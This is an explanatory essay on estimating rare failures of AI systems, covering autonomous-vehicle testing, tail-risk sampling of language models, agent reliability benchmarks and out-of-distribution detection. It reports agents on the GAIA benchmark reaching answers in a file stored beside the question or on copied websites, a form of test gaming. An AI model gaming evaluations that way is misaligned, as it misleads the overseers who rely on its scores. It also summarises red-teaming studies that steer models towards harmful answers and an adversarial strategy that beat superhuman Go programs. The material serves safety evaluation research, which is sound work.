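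Engineers often protect hardware by installing three copies of a component and using the majority's output. Software can be protected in a similar way by having separate teams write three versions of a program. If each version fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could confirm each version's failure rate in a reasonable time and use it to calculate the rate of joint failures. But the calculation depends on independence, and people who write the same program tend to find the same parts difficult. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

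Tests can easily miss a dangerous amount of overlap. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed the versions failed independently, they would overestimate the system's reliability more than 300-fold. Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same shortcut. Three networks trained on the lesion photographs from the ruler example could all base their votes on the ruler. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many copies or users of a system fail at once for the same reason.

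### New software, old evidence

All these test distances assume that the system stays the same throughout testing. But developers test to find and repair faults, and Butler and Finelli point out that each repair creates a new, untested program. Developers then have to estimate its reliability by extrapolating from the record of earlier versions.

In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after one repair to under 0.1% after six. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if this trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the program up to the aircraft standard. But the last fault to be repaired would be so rare that testers would wait about 340,000 years for it to appear.

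In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) put software updates first among the weaknesses of the RAND calculation. Each update or change in the surroundings where the cars drive may invalidate earlier driving experience. Koopman added that the human death rate used for comparison varies a lot with conditions, so companies can choose a rate that makes their cars look safer.

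Suppose that a fleet of 10,000 cars drives day and night, receives new software every week, and has no deaths. Each version covers 42 million miles. If engineers count only the current version's miles, the rule of three rules out only death rates above 7.1 per 100 million miles. That limit is more than six times the human rate in the RAND report, and even ten years without a death would not lower it.

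How many earlier test miles should still count after an update is a matter of judgement. Discarding them all is surely too strict when the update changes only the colour of a menu. In conventional software, engineers can often show that changing one part leaves another alone. This is harder with a neural network, because retraining adjusts weights that the network uses in many situations at once. A fix for failures involving people in yellow raincoats might alter how the car responds to road signs. Developers can rerun every recorded failure to check that the old fixes still hold, but the new version may have lost some ability that no test covers. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of one system with equal scores on ordinary tests behaved differently under stress tests, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that rare behaviour is unchanged.

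### Simulating dangerous traffic

Simulated driving is cheap and harms nobody, but an ordinary simulated mile is as uneventful as a real one. Developers can instead make dangerous events common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. The technique is *importance sampling*. If x is everything that happens in one simulated drive, P(x) is its probability on real roads and Q(x) its probability in the simulation, then over n drives

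$$\text{estimated crash rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

The bracket is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and the fraction reduces the weight of events that the simulation has made more common than they are in real driving.

For example, suppose a driver cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and one such cut-in out of 20 causes a crash. The true rate is then one crash in 200,000 encounters. In 10,000 encounters of realistic traffic, we would expect one cut-in and probably no crash. If the simulation makes drivers cut in sharply in one encounter out of 10, the same 10,000 encounters contain about 1,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. We count each crash as a thousandth of a crash, because the simulation made cut-ins a thousand times too common. The estimate is therefore 0.05 crashes in 10,000 encounters, or one in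 200,000, which matches the true rate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when a vehicle near a simulated test car should make a dangerous move. They removed the training steps that carried no risk of a crash, more than 99% of the total, because the network learned nothing from them. In the resulting traffic, the test car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in realistic traffic on a two-lane highway. Once the researchers corrected for the added danger, the two methods gave matching crash rates. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million short drives in realistic traffic, compared with 91,000 in the dangerous traffic.

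The team also drove a real car with automated driving software around two test tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles. The tests needed about 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision as more than 20 million drives on either track in realistic traffic. The correction is mathematically sound.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of P, however, which comes from recordings of ordinary driving. If the recordings contain half as many sharp cut-ins as real roads do, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be half the true one. The simulation could also produce only a limited set of events. At each step, a surrounding vehicle could change lanes to the left or right, or choose one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking. The simulation could not produce a mattress in the road. Feng and colleagues mention a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers.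 They covered two, the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles, and left weather, roadworks and traffic signs for later research. In his talk, Koopman made the same complaint about simulators and closed test tracks in general, saying that they only test "things you have thought of".

### Asking a language model ten thousand times

Language models have an extra source of rare failures. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question well a thousand times and badly the next time. Researchers have mostly studied this with harmful requests, where a bad answer is fairly easy to define, but the same statistics apply to ordinary mistakes.

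Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small models trained to refuse them. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Two of the models swapped places in the safety ranking after about 1,000 tries. So testing with one answer per question, which is common practice, can mislead people about both the risk and the ranking of the models.

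To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that made harmful answers more likely, sampled from this altered version, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the altered one. This matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which are closer to the errors discussed here. It requires access to the model's inner workings and a second program to classify answers as bad or not. The estimate omits any kind of failure that this program misses.

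The estimate also applies only to one wording of one question. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To know how often a model fails in use, we need to know how that chance varies across all the questions people will ask, including the few where it is highest.

### Forecasting the worst question

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst questions from a small test. For each test question they measured the chance of the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n exceeds. It is a rough forecast of the worst chance to expect among n questions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions

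$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

with constants C and k that the researchers fitted to the ten highest-scoring questions in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 test questions gets a bad answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and according to the formula it shrinks by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 questions should therefore get a bad answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test questions once would probably see nothing wrong.

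Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in about a third of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low more than twice as often. An error of a factor of ten is large, but it may be acceptable for an early warning.

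The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many questions as the test, and checking them at the billions of questions that popular models receive would have been too expensive. The line was fitted to only ten points, so the result also depends on which test questions happened to be chosen. A more basic limitation is that the researchers drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source. They did not study distribution shift, and they note that people may use models in new settings as they learn what the models can do. A forecast based on earlier questions would then not account for the new uses.

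### Newer methods

Several papers from 2026 make such estimates more efficient or extend them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, don't use an altered model. They have the original model begin many answers, check its internal activity for signs that an answer is heading towards the rare event, and devote more of the sampling to continuing those answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples the model's internal activations instead of text, because text is made of separate words that can't be varied by small degrees.

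*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) distinguishes its method, which estimates the chance of a rare answer to a fixed input, from red teaming, which searches for inputs that make a model fail. A successful search proves that a failure exists, but it does not show how often the failure happens. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

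*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how likely a given level of bad behaviour is over a specified distribution of prompts. It criticises evaluations that only count failures because they can't tell very low failure rates apart. For example, by the rule of three, a test of 1,000 conversations without a failure can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

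To use any of these methods, someone must first specify which inputs to draw and what counts as a failure. The skin-lesion network that relied on rulers shows why this is difficult. To estimate its error at a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, researchers would have to get photographs from such a clinic or think of adding rulers to the ones they had. Either way, they would also need the correct diagnoses. Winkler and colleagues could measure how much scale bars impaired diagnosis because they already suspected a problem with them.

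The Good–Turing estimate covers failures that nobody has described, but it gives only their total probability, and it holds only if the future resembles the log. Koopman concluded from this, in the 2018 position paper behind *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that because developers can't find every surprise beforehand, a car also needs some way to detect when it is meeting one.

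## Do more capable models still make blunders of this kind?

By July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. It then did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. OpenAI acknowledges in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the low scores puzzled it.

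Researchers call this unevenness *jagged intelligence*. A jagged system does very well on some hard tasks and fails at others that look similar or easier. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading systems in February 2026 still struggled with tasks such as counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work.

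Jaggedness makes it hard to guess q, the chance of a blunder. A person who can prove a theorem can almost certainly count the chairs in a photograph, so people who have seen the proof don't usually check the counting. The same inference is risky with a language model, but participants in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues still made it.

### Mitchell's argument

In her essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved weather forecasts. But she criticizes benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to measure and advertise their models, and gives several reasons why a high score can overstate what a model can do.

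Test questions, or close copies of them, may have been in the training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions also doesn't measure accuracy on slightly different ones. A model may get right answers for the wrong reasons, like the network that relied on rulers. Tests made for people also rely on assumptions that may not hold for machines. For example, a bar exam is a reasonable test of law graduates partly because none of them has memorised a large part of the internet. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models now pass medical exams, but in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

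Mitchell's explanation is that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, whereas people seek out information, act on the world and care about the results. She concludes that whatever picture of the world these models have is unlike ours, so it fails in places where ours wouldn't. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

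Her warnings about benchmarks would apply to a model of any ability. The explanation is more doubtful, and so is her claim that the strange failures have persisted as systems have progressed. Much of her evidence comes from old models, including GPT-4, from 2023, and the skin-lesion network, from 2018.

### The five small kiwis

Mitchell's best-known example is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185.

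In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses like this one to primary-school word problems. Every model they tested did worse, and the largest drop was 65%. Scores also fell when they changed only the numbers in a problem. The kiwi mistake looks like a shortcut that usually works in school problems, where nearly every number is used in the calculation and "but" often comes before something to subtract.

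This was good evidence that the models of 2024 could pass a test of school arithmetic without being reliable at it. Some models have since proved research theorems. The result is poor evidence about those models, and quoting the 65% as if it described them would be a mistake.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a more current test, and a harder one to prepare for. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, designed the games to be new to every player. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nothing explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by comparing the number of actions with a baseline from people who were also new to the game:

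$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, which makes slow play look very bad. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the AI scores 1%. An agent that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score just under 8%.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score in July, at 7.78%. These low scores partly reflected real failure, because no leading model got past the first level of one six-level game. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in September and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from three companies above 97%.

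Those high scores depend on the harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports how three of the newer models did on the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
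|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Some of the apparent stupidity was forgetting caused by the software around the model. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on two settings that retain its reasoning and compress its history, and the model then solved all six levels of the game it had been stuck on. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, would probably not count that result. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*,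 he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

A gap that looked fundamental in March had mostly closed by September. These results count heavily against the view that language models can't cope with novelty. They also pose a problem for Mitchell's explanation, because the games reward the active search for information that she thinks the models lack.

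The gap hasn't closed for every model, though. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier tests in the ARC series and 2.55% on the third. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82%. Even allowing for the harsh scoring, a buyer who had seen only the first two results would have badly misjudged either model. The same weights can also lose 16 to 48 points with a different harness, so a company that installs one of the best models in its own software can't assume it will get the score that model got on the test.

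Models that solve a benchmark can also still be unreliable at real work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its index of general capability. Failing to meet that standard is much less serious than making a dangerous blunder, though.

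### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much more reliable AI systems have become as their abilities have grown. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, and that many kinds of failure, including invented facts, have become less likely. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, find only small improvements over 24 months of model releases. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of reliability. Bengio and colleagues call a system reliable to the extent that it works as its developer or user intended, so greater accuracy counts as greater reliability. Rabanser and colleagues try to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

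Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, meaning the models could use tools and take actions. One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps.

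The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details of the agent's surroundings that shouldn't matter, such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They then used a language model to check the records for broken rules. From these results they calculated scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions they took from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous.

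### Consistency

The main measure of consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task, its score for that task is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 90%. The first always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. It scores a perfect 1, and once its owner knows which task it fails at, a person can do that one. The second agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, every time. It scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. Its chance of completing five runs of the same task without a failure is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and its owner never knows which run to check. (With only five runs per task, luck would raise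 its measured score to about 0.71 on average.)

Outcome consistency improved little across the 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computing they used varied a lot. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so its runs differ more.

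The formula gives an agent that always fails a task the same consistency score as one that always succeeds. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that succeeds 50.3% of the time has only 0.55. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.85. A model that always failed a task and now solves it four times out of five has clearly improved, yet its score on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.36. Flat consistency while accuracy rises is therefore less worrying than it sounds.

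### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness here means an agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Many lost more when the instructions were reworded, which is odd because changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan" leaves the task the same, while a broken tool is a real obstacle. The newest models handled rewording well on τ-bench. On GAIA, several still lost a lot of accuracy, perhaps because an agent that slightly misreads an open question may start a completely different search and never get back to the right one.

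Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that an agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. An agent that fails one task in five and reports 80% confidence on every task is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which tasks it failed. Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

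The score for safety has the same form as the product for expected loss:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

The most recent models broke far fewer rules than the early ones. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score by averaging the other three dimensions. They leave safety out because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

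Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* provide figures for comparing two OpenAI models, which give a sense of the sizes involved.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
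| Tasks without a violation | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 is much more accurate than the older model and estimates its own accuracy better. Rewording no longer lowers its performance on these tasks, so there is some evidence that sensitivity to phrasing, which is related to the kiwi problem, can disappear. Its consistency has barely changed. It breaks a rule in 6.4% of tasks, slightly more often than the older model, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be due to chance. The violations have an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

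GPT-5.5 is less consistent when the work is less structured. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The tracker also shows that, on GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable than its predecessor.

### How much the study can support

The size of the reported lag between reliability and accuracy depends partly on the choice of scale. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, a much wider range than overall reliability's 0.69 to 0.87, but reliability had less room to rise. Going from the lowest score to the highest closes 76% of the gap to a perfect score for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still lags by this measure, but by less.

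Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and that a language model judged the violations. They also used only one harness for each benchmark. This looks like a serious limitation after the ARC-AGI-3 results, since the harness may have caused some of the inconsistency. However, they removed deliberate randomness from the models' answers wherever the settings allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones they tested.

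Four readers noticed that the project's original formula gave a score of zero to any task without a unanimous result. An audit then found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file stored beside the question or on websites that had copied the benchmark. The researchers corrected the formula, blocked access to the answers and added newer models. They report that the general trend held. Even the newest models in the study predate GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

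The study's most important limitation for tail risk is its small number of runs. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs, so by the rule of three even a perfect record would only rule out a failure rate above about 2.3%. The study measures failures common enough for a customer to notice within a week, and a blunder that happens once in 10,000 refunds would almost certainly not appear in it.

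### Would enough capability solve the problem?

Many people in the field expect models to become more reliable as they become more capable, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Newer models no longer make many of the mistakes that made older ones look foolish. Tool faults cause them few problems, and in half a year models went from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-3 to solving it.

There is also a mathematical argument. The average of some squared numbers is never less than the square of their average. An agent with average accuracy a must therefore have an outcome consistency of at least

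$$C_{\text{out}} \ge (2a-1)^2$$

This guarantees a consistency score of only 0.36 at an accuracy of 80%, but 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that is nearly always right can't be very inconsistent. A perfect agent would also be perfectly calibrated if it claimed complete confidence in every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfectly accurate model but think it has almost no practical relevance to less accurate ones. They argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably stay that way for the foreseeable future, because researchers write harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail at a known set of tasks, failures its owner can fix or avoid, while the other fails at different tasks each time.

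The argument about harder benchmarks is less convincing for a company whose task is fixed. An airline's refund rules don't get harder when benchmarks do, and an agent that handles 80% of refunds correctly today may handle 99.9% in a few years. The argument is more convincing for people who respond to each improvement by handing over harder work with less supervision. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant while someone reviews its work, but would be unacceptable working alone. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that no combination of current methods gives the high reliability that critical uses require.

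The inequality also applies only to tasks like those in the test, and getting better at them may not help a model in situations the test leaves out. The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go.

### The Go programs that lost to a ring of stones

KataGo is a program that plays Go better than any person. It learned by playing millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

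The attacker's most effective strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then to surround the ring from outside. A moderately strong human player would see the danger, but KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it, and lost the whole ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method from records of the games. Playing without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the game hopeless for him. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

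The probable reason is that strong programs hardly ever produce such rings when they play each other, so the training data contained few of them. The ring was an edge case, in Koopman's sense, for several programs.

Because this was a deliberate attack, it is only limited evidence about accidents. The attackers used a lot of computing power to find the weakness. Ordinary opponents would rarely stumble on it, so KataGo's chance of such a blunder in normal games was tiny. But the weakness was there all along, even though KataGo's average skill exceeded that of every human player, and its results against strong opponents had given no sign of it.

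The fault was hard to repair. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others. One trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. The other used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, mostly with new versions of the same ring.

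## Can a system tell when it is out of its depth?

If KataGo had flagged the ring of stones as unfamiliar, a person could have taken over, and the weakness would have done little harm. Engineers call it *deferral* when a system passes a case to a person or a safe fallback, such as pulling over, instead of deciding it. Deferral raises c, the chance that someone catches a blunder in time, without requiring the system to know the right answer.

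A system can detect that it is out of its depth only if some signal differs between the cases it will get right and the ones it will get wrong. The usual signal is confidence, the probability the system assigns to its own answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two hypothetical systems each decide 1,000 cases and get 900 right. System A reports 90% confidence on every case, while system B reports 99% on 900 cases and 9% on the other 100.

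| System | Reported confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 99% | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| B | 9% | 100 | 9 | 91 |

Both systems are calibrated, as each row of the table shows. But if a person can decide only 100 of the cases, A's owner may as well pick them at random, and A would have got about 90 of them right. B's owner can hand over the 100 cases marked 9%, only nine of which B would have got right. The error rate on the remaining 900 then falls to 1%.

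B is better at discrimination, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and B scores 0.95. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If B reported 70% and 60% instead of 99% and 9%, an engineer with enough checked cases could work out how often B is right at each level. This correction would not help A separate right answers from wrong ones, because A reports the same confidence for every answer. Unfortunately, the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested improved more reliably in calibration than in discrimination.

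Both measures are also averages over the test cases. Suppose B is given ten cases of a kind not in its training data, reports 99% confidence on each and gets them all wrong. The accuracy of its 99%-confidence answers falls only to 97.9%, and the deferral rule catches none of the ten.

### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect confidence to fall as inputs become less like the training data. In a common type of network it can rise instead. A ReLU network consists of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region it computes a score for each class by a linear formula. A last step turns the scores into confidences. With two classes whose scores differ by g, the confidence in the leading class is

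$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If we multiply all of an input's numbers by an ever larger factor, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on the scores follow straight lines with different slopes, so the gap between them grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. Roughly ten times as far out, the gap is 20 and the confidence is 99.9999998%.

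Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for almost every starting input. Their theorem assumes a piecewise-linear network, inputs that can grow without limit, and no two classes with identical slopes in the same region. The last assumption is mild, but the second fails for photographs because a pixel has a maximum brightness. Today's language models also contain components that the theorem doesn't cover. Some other classifiers don't have this flaw. A radial basis function network computes its scores from an input's distance to stored examples, so it spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from all of them.

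Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images, using a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They then trained a second network with random noise as half of its training images. They trained it to spread its confidence evenly over the classes when given noise or the most misleading variations of it. In the table, an image "gets through" if the network's confidence meets a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

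| Unfamiliar images | Average confidence, ordinary network | Gets through | Average confidence, noise-trained network | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Other everyday objects | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 67.7% |

The noise training did not reduce accuracy on familiar images, and it nearly solved the problem for noise and house numbers. It did not help with photographs of other objects or of classrooms, which resemble the training images more closely. Most edge cases on a road or in a clinic are probably also close to the training data. Koopman's damp road, for example, lies between two familiar conditions, so a method that lowers confidence only far from the training data wouldn't flag it.

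### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers could instead build a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. They would have plenty of familiar examples to train it on, but few or none of the inputs it is supposed to flag. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this can work. They call an input unfamiliar if it belongs to a category absent from the training data. They call the task learnable if some training method, given only familiar examples, gets closer and closer to the best rule it could choose as the number of examples grows, in every situation under consideration.

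A detector cannot learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs if it must handle every possible situation, because the same input can be familiar or unfamiliar. For example, a photograph could show either a common mole or a rare disease missing from the training data. Whether the detector should flag it depends on how often the disease will occur among future patients, and the training data contain no information about that. The only exception is when the detector can choose only among rules that all flag the same inputs.

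Ruling out overlap doesn't make the task possible in general. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for families of rules that meet three conditions: for every input, some rule in the family would flag it; the family has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility in Ben-David's bound; and there is no limit on how many inputs its rules can accept as familiar. Ordinary networks generally meet the first two. The task is hard because a new photograph of a familiar kind also differs from every training photograph, and a finite set of examples can't show exactly where the familiar kind ends.

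The third condition fails if the number of possible inputs is finite, and Fang and colleagues show that standard networks can then learn the task, provided there is no overlap. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but it is so large that the guarantee, which applies only as the data grow, offers little reassurance. They also find the task learnable when unfamiliar images have clearly different subjects and styles from familiar ones, which fits the success with house numbers. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker standard of learnability, under which several of the negative results become positive, though the task can still fail that standard even without overlap.

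A detector built for one clinic may still work well, since the theorems concern guarantees over a very wide range of situations. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. The missing guarantee matters for tail risk because developers can't check a detector on inputs nobody has thought of.

### Why language models guess

A language model could defer simply by replying "I don't know", but it often produces a *hallucination* instead, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

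They trace the problem first to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays don't, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with 99% probability the model's error rate satisfies

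$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{m} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If a fifth of 100 million examples are birthdays that appear once, and δ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong.

The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of facts seen only once in the training data to approximate the chance that the next question will be about a birthday missing from that data. A model that guesses such a birthday will be wrong 364 times in 365.

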